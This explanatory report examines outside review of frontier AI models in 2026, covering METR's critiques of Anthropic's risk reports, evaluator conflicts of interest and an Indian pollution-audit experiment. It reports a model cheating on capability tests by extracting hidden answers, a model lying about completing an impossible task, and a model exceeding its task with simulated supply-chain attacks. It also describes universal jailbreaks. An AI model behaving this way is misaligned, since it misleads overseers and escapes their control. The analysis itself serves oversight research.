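METR (2026) judged the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this judgment because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release it.

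### The survey of 16 staff

The same problem was more serious in METR's third review, published on May 8, 2026. METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, the section on automated research in its February risk report. Anthropic argued there that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

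METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had become too good at most of the company's own autonomy tests for those tests to be very informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

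Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but it doesn't show that the person believed the model fell below the threshold. METR proposed reporting instead that 15 people had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one had not directly answered.

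The survey would have been flawed even without the miscount, because its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box. All 16 employees could have picked it while believing there was a substantial chance that Anthropic was wrong. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

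Anthropic had also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five to change their minds, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. It also worried about the survey's wording, because Anthropic had named the survey after the danger level it was meant to rule in or out, and had introduced the key table as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge such questions well, given what it had learned from its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity.

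Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because research might speed up enormously even if Opus 4.6 could not do all of a researcher's work. METR gives the example of AI systems that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as work on biological weapons, without defending the assumption that models would automate AI research first. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted to see the argument for it.

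### Why METR agreed anyway

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. This is not a contradiction, because a conclusion can be true even when the evidence offered for it would look the same if it were false.

Evidence strongly supports a conclusion only if it would probably have looked different had the conclusion been false. As an invented example, suppose the survey had a 95% chance of coming out as it did if the risk were very low, and an 80% chance if the risk were worrying. Someone who was 90% confident beforehand that the risk was very low should become only about 91% confident, because the survey would probably have reassured its readers either way.

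METR (2026) wrote that on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone, it would "likely disagree" with the report's conclusion. METR had better evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the model's months of public use. There were no credible reports in that time of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research, and someone would probably have noticed if it could. Anthropic had also privately given METR other material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but would not have been enough without the outside evidence.

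Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 turned out to be right, but its published evidence did not justify its confidence. Some of the best evidence for that conclusion existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. A developer that relies on the same sort of survey for a more dangerous model may get the same reassuring answer. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's newer models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

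The review came late because METR was examining a written report on a model already in use. It began on March 6, a month after the release, when Anthropic gave METR a non-public document with some of the supporting evidence. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and its finished review on April 27. None of these steps took unreasonably long, but for the review to inform the release, Anthropic would have had to write its report earlier and hold the model back for about two months while METR worked. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had to note that its findings did not apply to that model.

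METR expected Anthropic to respond by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that survey respondents were asked about. These corrections would make the report more accurate without making the survey much better evidence.

### Who has delayed a release

Several launches in 2026 did run into delays or restrictions. None of the published accounts traces the delay to a hired or invited reviewer.

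OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because of its own tests, not an outside review. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided in August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. It released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits both internal and external testing with helping make the model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards). Outside testers therefore seem to have helped improve the safeguards during the delay.

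Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to postpone the launch of GPT-5.6 in June while officials examined the security risks. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. R&D World reports that the company gave the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to selected partners on June 26. The general release followed on July 9.

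METR (2026) published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, while the general release was still on hold. It had tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

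METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is much weaker than a measurement, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". This was the only review that arrived in time to support a further delay, and it gave no reason for one.

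The most drastic intervention of the year began with a finding by outside researchers whom the developer had not chosen. PBS reported that in June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the guardrails of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. The government banned foreign nationals from using Fable and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all users. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), relaying an Axios story, cites a source who said Anthropic had completed testing with the government before the release. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls after working with Anthropic for two weeks.

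### A review that changed the safeguards

Outside testers had found a broadly similar weakness in GPT-5.5 before its release in April. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works across many requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that an outside review changed what a developer released, because the finding was specific and came early enough for OpenAI to act on it.

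The institute could not confirm that the changes worked, because OpenAI had supplied a wrongly configured version that kept it from checking the final safeguards. OpenAI relied instead on separate testing campaigns with outside experts, and reports that its final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that those campaigns had verified. It released the model without waiting for the institute to try again. Transformer argued that this kind of testing is of limited use if the testers cannot verify the result and the company has no obligation to listen to them.

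The GPT-5.5 and Fable cases suggest that the recipient's power to act matters at least as much as the finding itself. The British institute reported its jailbreak to OpenAI, which could decide how to respond, while Jassy went to officials who could restrict a product within hours. The Fable episode shows that outside evidence can stop a deployment if it reaches someone with the power to act on it, but that does not make it a good model for oversight. The source in the Axios story said the government gave Anthropic no details of the threat, and two weeks later most of the disruption was over.

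System cards also contain findings that apparently informed readers without delaying a release. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. This is useful to anyone who uses the model to write code. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that the British institute found that, when the instructions made the limits explicit, Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task and even carried out simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI released both models.

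### Three different effects

A review can change a deployment decision, improve the developer's written argument or inform the public afterwards. Most of the visible effects so far have been improvements to the written argument and information for the public. The table below gives the timing of each review and the changes that followed.

| Review | When it reached the public | Change to the model or its release | Change to the developer's written case |
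|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4 | On release day | Anthropic fixed the main fault, which it already knew about | Anthropic published the advice with a reply |
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 | 159 days after Opus 4's release | None to these models; possible changes to later training | Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 35 days after release | None visible | Revisions met eight of METR's objections |
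| METR on automated research and Opus 4.6 | 92 days after release | None visible | METR expected two corrections |
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.5 | With the system card | OpenAI changed the safeguards | OpenAI disclosed that the institute could not verify the fix |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 days before general release | None visible | None visible |

Improving a written argument is worthwhile, but it can be mistaken for making a model safer. When Anthropic rewrites a vague claim and METR drops its objection, the model is as dangerous as it was before. For two of its reviews, METR published one version responding to the original report and another responding to the expected revision, and recommended that readers use the first. This was sensible, because someone who read only the second would not learn how many problems the developer had missed on its own.

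The public record probably understates the effect on decisions. A developer that expects METR to ask awkward questions may do better work beforehand, or drop a weak model before any reviewer sees it, and neither would show up in a system card. OpenAI also says its Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal version of the account of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards when it found those safeguards sufficient. It is unclear how much the institute's jailbreak influenced that discussion.

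What developers say the reviews are for also matters. In 2025, OpenAI described outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for claims about safety, which a review can do without changing a decision. Some reviews, such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, could not have changed a release decision because they were not tied to any release.

### Independence without power

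Some people will see METR's May review as proof of its independence. METR depends on the company's cooperation, yet it publicly said that the company's main evidence was poor and that the company had misreported a survey. A reviewer that only wanted to keep its client happy would not have written that. Anthropic's decision to publish Apollo's advice is also some evidence of independence, because the company could have asked for a milder summary or left the advice out.

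Others will see the same episodes as evidence that outside review is weak, because the criticism did Anthropic so little harm. METR's review appeared three months after the model went on sale, and its overall conclusion was favourable. Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic never released to the public. On this view, developers can tolerate harsh reviews because they know the reviews will not interfere with their plans, and can even cite them as a sign of openness.

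Both readings seem largely right, because they concern different things. The May review is good evidence that METR can criticise an argument freely. It gives little evidence of whether METR could dispute a conclusion as freely, since METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in all three of these reviews. That agreement is not suspicious in itself, because the models were probably low-risk, and a completely independent reviewer would have agreed too. But the record does not include the harder case, in which a reviewer tells a developer before release that the final version of a valuable model is too dangerous.

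Until that happens, nobody can know how a developer would respond. Apollo Research, which has worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in its principles for embedded evaluation that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating serious findings. Continuous assessment would address the delay that made METR's May review too late to matter for Opus 4.6. An escalation procedure would get a warning to senior people, who could still release the model.

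## How a reviewer comes to depend on the developer

METR has criticised Anthropic's arguments in public. Whether it could as easily dispute a conclusion that Anthropic badly wanted depends partly on what it would lose by doing so. A reviewer can lose many things besides a fee, and most of its ties to a developer remain even when the developer doesn't pay it.

Developers and reviewers disagree about what independence requires. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, calls for stricter terms, under which reviewers are not owned or governed by any developer, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

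### Bias without dishonesty

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study how people make decisions, argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that an honest auditor can read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour without noticing. They thought this much more common than deliberate lying, which in their view explains few bad audits. People tend to picture a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, as when a reviewer finds something dangerous but, wanting the next contract, reports that the model is safe.

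Their evidence included an experiment on the sale of a fictional company. Participants played the buyer, the seller, or an auditor working for one of them, and all estimated the company's value from the same information. The sellers' auditors publicly gave higher values than the buyers' auditors, possibly out of loyalty. The researchers then asked the auditors for their private estimates and promised to reward them for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. The auditors had apparently come to believe the figures that suited their clients.

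The role-play about an invented company suggests that a sincere reviewer can still be biased, and that a reward for accuracy may come too late once someone has formed a view. It cannot show how large the bias would be in a review of a frontier model. Field evidence on paid inspectors is a better guide to that.

This kind of bias requires ambiguous evidence, which is common in AI reviews. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much that METR declined to rely on any of them, but a reviewer with a preference could have picked one and defended it in good faith. A tester may also stop after a reassuring result but spend the rest of the week looking for a fault in the test after an alarming one. Anthropic did something similar when it followed up only on the worrying answers to its staff survey.

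### Fees, repeat work and other business

A fixed fee for a single review is the easiest kind of dependence to manage. If the developer must pay it regardless of the findings, the fee gives the reviewer no reason to be lenient. OpenAI says it pays its assessors this way.

A fixed fee does not remove the reviewer's hope of repeat work. Suppose a developer orders one review a year and has a 90% chance each year of rehiring a friendly reviewer. The reviewer can expect nine more reviews on average. If a harsh report cuts the yearly chance to 50%, it can expect only one more. The harsh report therefore costs the reviewer eight expected fees, even though no payment depended on its findings. The developer doesn't have to make a threat, because the reviewer can work this out alone.

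A reviewer may also sell other services to the developer, buy its products or resell them. This business can be worth far more than the reviews, and a harsh finding could damage it.

### The Accenture agreement

Anthropic pays Accenture a fee and also does a great deal of other business with it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared on September 18, the same day as the Forum's letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, including testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment.

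Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The $1 billion is an expected investment in capacity, not Accenture's fee. Accenture's own investment may create the stronger tie, because it will presumably recover that money only if developers keep letting its evaluators in.

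Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic was right to be open about this, but its openness does not make Accenture more independent.

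Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, they announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, set up a joint business group and invest together in a centre for Claude projects. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also offers its clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and promotes Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic.

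Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude. If its evaluators concluded that a new Claude model was too dangerous to deploy, they would damage a business their employer is building, even if Anthropic welcomed the finding. Accenture is also a customer with good reason to care whether Claude is safe for its own staff, which could make it a demanding critic. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will also help it evaluate models.

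Accenture therefore fails the Forum's condition on other significant business. It might pass Anthropic's test, because a firm of its size is unlikely to depend on one AI company for much of its income. But Faculty, and the careers of the people who manage the account, may depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture as a whole does. Accenture's operational independence from Anthropic is also debatable, because so many of its programmers use Claude Code.

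### Ties that remain without a fee

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described an earlier policy under which METR might accept such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

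METR refuses cash from the companies it reviews, but it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Developers charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text, so free tokens amount to free use. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is still accepting something very valuable. Gyges argues that tokens are the main product these companies sell and that METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling the ones it gets, though Gyges is sure that METR would never do this.

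When METR uses free tokens to test a developer's model, it gets access to what it has to examine, much as an auditor does not pay to see a company's accounts. But METR also saves money by using free tokens for its own research and engineering, and a developer could take that benefit away. After its recent fundraising, METR could probably survive the loss.

Only the developer can grant access to unreleased models, and donations cannot replace that access. METR published at least eight pieces of work on Anthropic's models and internal systems between late October 2025 and early November 2026. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would lose much of its subject matter and one of its best arguments to donors and recruits. Gyges thinks METR's staff know very well that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

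The hope of future access could affect a reviewer's findings just as the hope of future fees could, and the developer loses even less by withdrawing access. Its reputation would suffer somewhat, though. Anthropic has publicly committed to embedded evaluators, and people would notice if METR left soon after a harsh report. This gives METR some protection that a little-known reviewer would lack, although protection from dismissal would be much stronger.

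### Donors who own shares in the developer

A reviewer can refuse a developer's money and still depend on donors who profit from the developer's success. These donors might never mention a finding, but the reviewer may know which of them could be unhappy with it.

Gyges traces one such connection between METR and Anthropic. The main backers of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that METR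 would get the money, but admits having no proof.

METR's public list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic announced in 2021 that both men had invested in its first funding round, though they may have sold their shares since. The list leaves out RAND and Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others".

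These ties seem weaker than a fee from Anthropic. METR's donors have presumably decided that they want scrutiny of AI companies, and METR has enough donors that losing one would not ruin it. Knowing the amounts still helps readers judge how large a tie is. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI models, lists every donation of at least $70,000 on its *Funders* page, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR's page names donors without giving amounts.

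Reviewers cannot easily be choosier about donors while money for this work is short. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund.

### Job offers and friendships

Individual reviewers can have career ties to a developer even if their employer takes no money from developers. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Someone who has recently left a developer may still share its assumptions, own stock in it or have a grudge against it, so past employment could bias a review for or against the developer.

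*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, by the social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026), examines the people and funders behind the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. Many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has long worried about AI. Some of the same people are also involved in more than one organisation. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

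Such a career does not show that anyone softened a finding, and a former OpenAI adviser may know better than most what to ask the company. The cases in Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, are more troubling because they concern people who worked on particular evaluations:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
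- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, appears as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Talks about a future job with the developer matter most, because a reviewer who hopes to be hired could lose that chance by criticizing the developer. A past job there shapes only the reviewer's point of view.

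Friendships between reviewers and developers' staff are harder to regulate. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. At the time, METR worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff could not meet the standard for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

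A friend at the developer can be useful to a reviewer, since people tell friends things they would not put in a document. But reviewers also tend to believe their friends, and may ask fewer questions when a friend explains away an odd result. It is also unpleasant to write publicly that a friend's work is poor, though METR did criticise Anthropic's survey in May.

### Goodfire and its two developers

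Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire as part of a $50 million funding round, which Goodfire announced. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that Anthropic may no longer hold the stake.

An investment by Anthropic could make Goodfire either more lenient or harsher toward OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns shares, it profits when Goodfire does well, which depends partly on keeping customers such as OpenAI happy. But Anthropic might also benefit from bad news about a rival. Nobody can tell from the investment alone which interest would be stronger.

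Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it could one day receive another such offer. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public has less need to rely on its findings than on METR's or Apollo's.

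### What AEF-1 forbids and what it asks reviewers to disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for such cases, AEF-1, which includes a checklist for reviewers to complete. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The standard therefore came from within the field it covers.

Under section 2.2, the developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the reviewer to state potential conflicts of interest clearly, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the reviewer. The checklist also includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. A reviewer with such a conflict can still meet the standard if it discloses the conflict.

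On the checklist for its November assessment, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman points out that this was correct, because someone discussing a job with Anthropic does not yet work there. The checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* did not mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI either. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which considers competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

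Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard does not cover some people and companies well. Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under review but not by its competitors, so OpenAI could control a reviewer of Anthropic without breaching it. Bak-Coleman then imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister. His evaluation group gets money from their father's charity, and the father may have invested in the company too. Midway through the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at the company at four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that the company will not invite him back if he is critical. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

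The gaps are real, but Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling such evaluations "clearly captured". AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts as well as specific questions, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. The public therefore learned about that conflict even though the checklist did not cover it. Readers had to find Cunningham's earlier job elsewhere. The examples show that AEF-1 relies too heavily on reviewers to volunteer information, but not that a conflict changed a finding.

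The main allegations are supported to different degrees.

| Alleged tie | What the organisations themselves have published | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Both companies advertise it | How much Accenture, and Faculty in particular, would lose without it |
| METR gets free tokens from developers | METR says so | What the tokens are worth |
| METR staff have friends at AI companies | METR says so, as Gyges quotes | Whether those friendships affected a review |
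| Coefficient Giving's money reached METR through RAND | METR's donor list names neither | Whether anyone intended it |
| A METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic | METR's disclosures, as Bak-Coleman reports | Whether this influenced the assessment |
| Anthropic invested in Goodfire | Goodfire's announcement, as Bak-Coleman reports | Whether Anthropic still has a stake or any control |

### Replies to the critics

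Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, but only part of the argument is about dependence. Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges jokes that METR's relevant staff might not be enough for a poker game, which is unfair because METR's website lists 25 technical staff, though not all of them evaluate models. The point about authority is correct, but it would also apply to a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic.

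Gyges also accuses METR of complicity for not correcting Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. In 2024, METR denied being an auditor, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records, but that denial came two years before Amodei's comparison, so it does not fully answer the charge.

METR discloses its ties, but this is only a partial defence. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and report the rest, and some of the best evidence against METR comes from METR itself. Disclosure lets readers decide how much to trust a finding, but they may not know how far to adjust for the conflict. It can also make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers who helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high exaggerated more if they had to disclose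 this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The effect may be weaker or absent for METR, which has a reputation to protect, as those advisers did not.

METR's published disagreements with Anthropic, which its defenders can also cite, do not rule out unconscious bias. A reviewer with such a bias can spot a bad survey and still be a little too ready to accept the conclusion.

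The most practical defence of using reviewers with ties to the industry is that few experts have none. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so many of the people who understand the training best have worked for one of them. A rule that excluded everyone with a former employer, friend or donor in the industry might leave reviews to people who could not do them well.

That is a reason not to exclude people, but disclosure rules should still be strong. Under the *PNAS* rule, authors report their recent interests, and AEF-1 could include a similar question without excluding any experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Its co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, so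 some reviewers already support some of the critics' demands.

Cooling-off periods would make experts scarcer, at least for a while. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise from American heart medicine. When two professional associations write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a relevant industry tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An organization reviewing AI could similarly let someone who is discussing a job with Anthropic help run the tests, while colleagues without such a tie decide what the results mean.

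## What happened in other fields where the inspected party pays

Nobody has measured how much ties to an AI developer change a reviewer's findings. That would require repeating many reviews with people who don't have those ties. Researchers have done something close to this in older fields, where companies have hired their own inspectors for decades. The best study is about factory pollution in western India.

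### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant and made filing inaccurate reports grounds for losing certification.

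By 2009, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the audit rules applied to. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform made four changes:

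- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

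Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare each auditor's figure with the college's reading of the same pollutant at the same place in the plant.

The difference was largest for particulates, the fine matter in chimney smoke. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. If plants had been aiming to comply as cheaply as possible, the colleges would have found the same cluster. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making numbers up. Apparently, writing down a figure just under the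 limit was cheaper than measuring. Some of the invented numbers made plants look dirtier than they were, since the colleges found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

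About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

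### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

Every plant in the Gujarat experiment's reformed group got the whole package of changes, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. The experiment therefore cannot show what would have happened if the researchers had changed only who paid, so it does not prove that inspectors should not take money from the companies they inspect.

Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns the auditor but the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, the auditor may still invent the numbers. Without repeat inspections, an auditor could take a higher fee and still not measure properly.

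The evidence on individual changes is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after the colleges rechecked their work there, perhaps because the firms realised they could be checked again. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking the auditors' work mattered. They don't show whether the source of the fee mattered.

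Plants in Gujarat still pay for their audits, but they can no longer choose the auditor or bargain over the price. Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed cost. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the experiment, reports that academic auditors also recheck the work under the new scheme.

### What a pass is worth

The Gujarat data can be used to work out how much a reader should learn from a favourable audit. As with Anthropic's staff survey, what matters is how much likelier the reassuring result is when the good news is true. If *a* is the chance that a clean plant passes and *b* is the chance that a dirty plant passes, then:

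odds that the plant is clean after a pass = odds before the pass × *a* / *b*

The data cover individual pollution readings, so "clean" here means that a reading was truly within the limit. Under the old system, 55.7% of readings were clean, but auditors passed 84.5%. Duflo and colleagues do not report how often auditors failed a clean reading. If auditors never did, *a* would be 100%, and the other 28.8 percentage points of passes would have gone to dirty readings. Dirty readings made up 44.3% of the total, so *b* would be 28.8 / 44.3, or 65%.

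A pass was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for a clean reading as for a dirty one. Before seeing the audit, a reader should have put the probability of a clean reading at 55.7%, or odds of about 1.26 to 1. A pass raises the odds to about 1.93 to 1, or a probability of 66%, which is a small increase for an audit that involved three visits and a formal report.

The same calculation gives very different results for particulates and for the reformed system.

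| Audits | Readings truly within the limit | Readings the auditor passed | Chance that a dirty reading passes | Chance that a passed reading is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, particulates only | 41% | 93% | 88% | 44% |
| Old system, all pollutants | 55.7% | 84.5% | 65% | 66% |
| Reformed system, all pollutants | 61.5% | 66.9% | 14% | 92% |

Under the old system, a plant that had passed its particulate test was still more likely than not to be over the limit. After the reform, a pass was good evidence that the plant was within it. Part of the 92% is due to the readings being cleaner to begin with, but a reader who started at 56%, as under the old system, would still have reached 90%.

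These figures assume that auditors never failed a clean reading, which is generous to the auditors. If they wrongly failed 5% of clean readings under the old system, they must have passed 71% of the dirty ones, and a pass would move the reader only to 63%. The figures could also be too harsh on the auditors. Pollution varies from day to day, and plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some plants may really have been cleaner on the day of the audit than when the colleges arrived.

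A fail from the same auditors would have been far stronger evidence than a pass, because they had good reason to pass a dirty plant that was paying them but little reason to fail a clean one. If they failed 1% of clean readings, they must have failed about 34% of dirty ones to match the totals. A fail would then raise the probability that a reading was over the limit from 44% to 96%.

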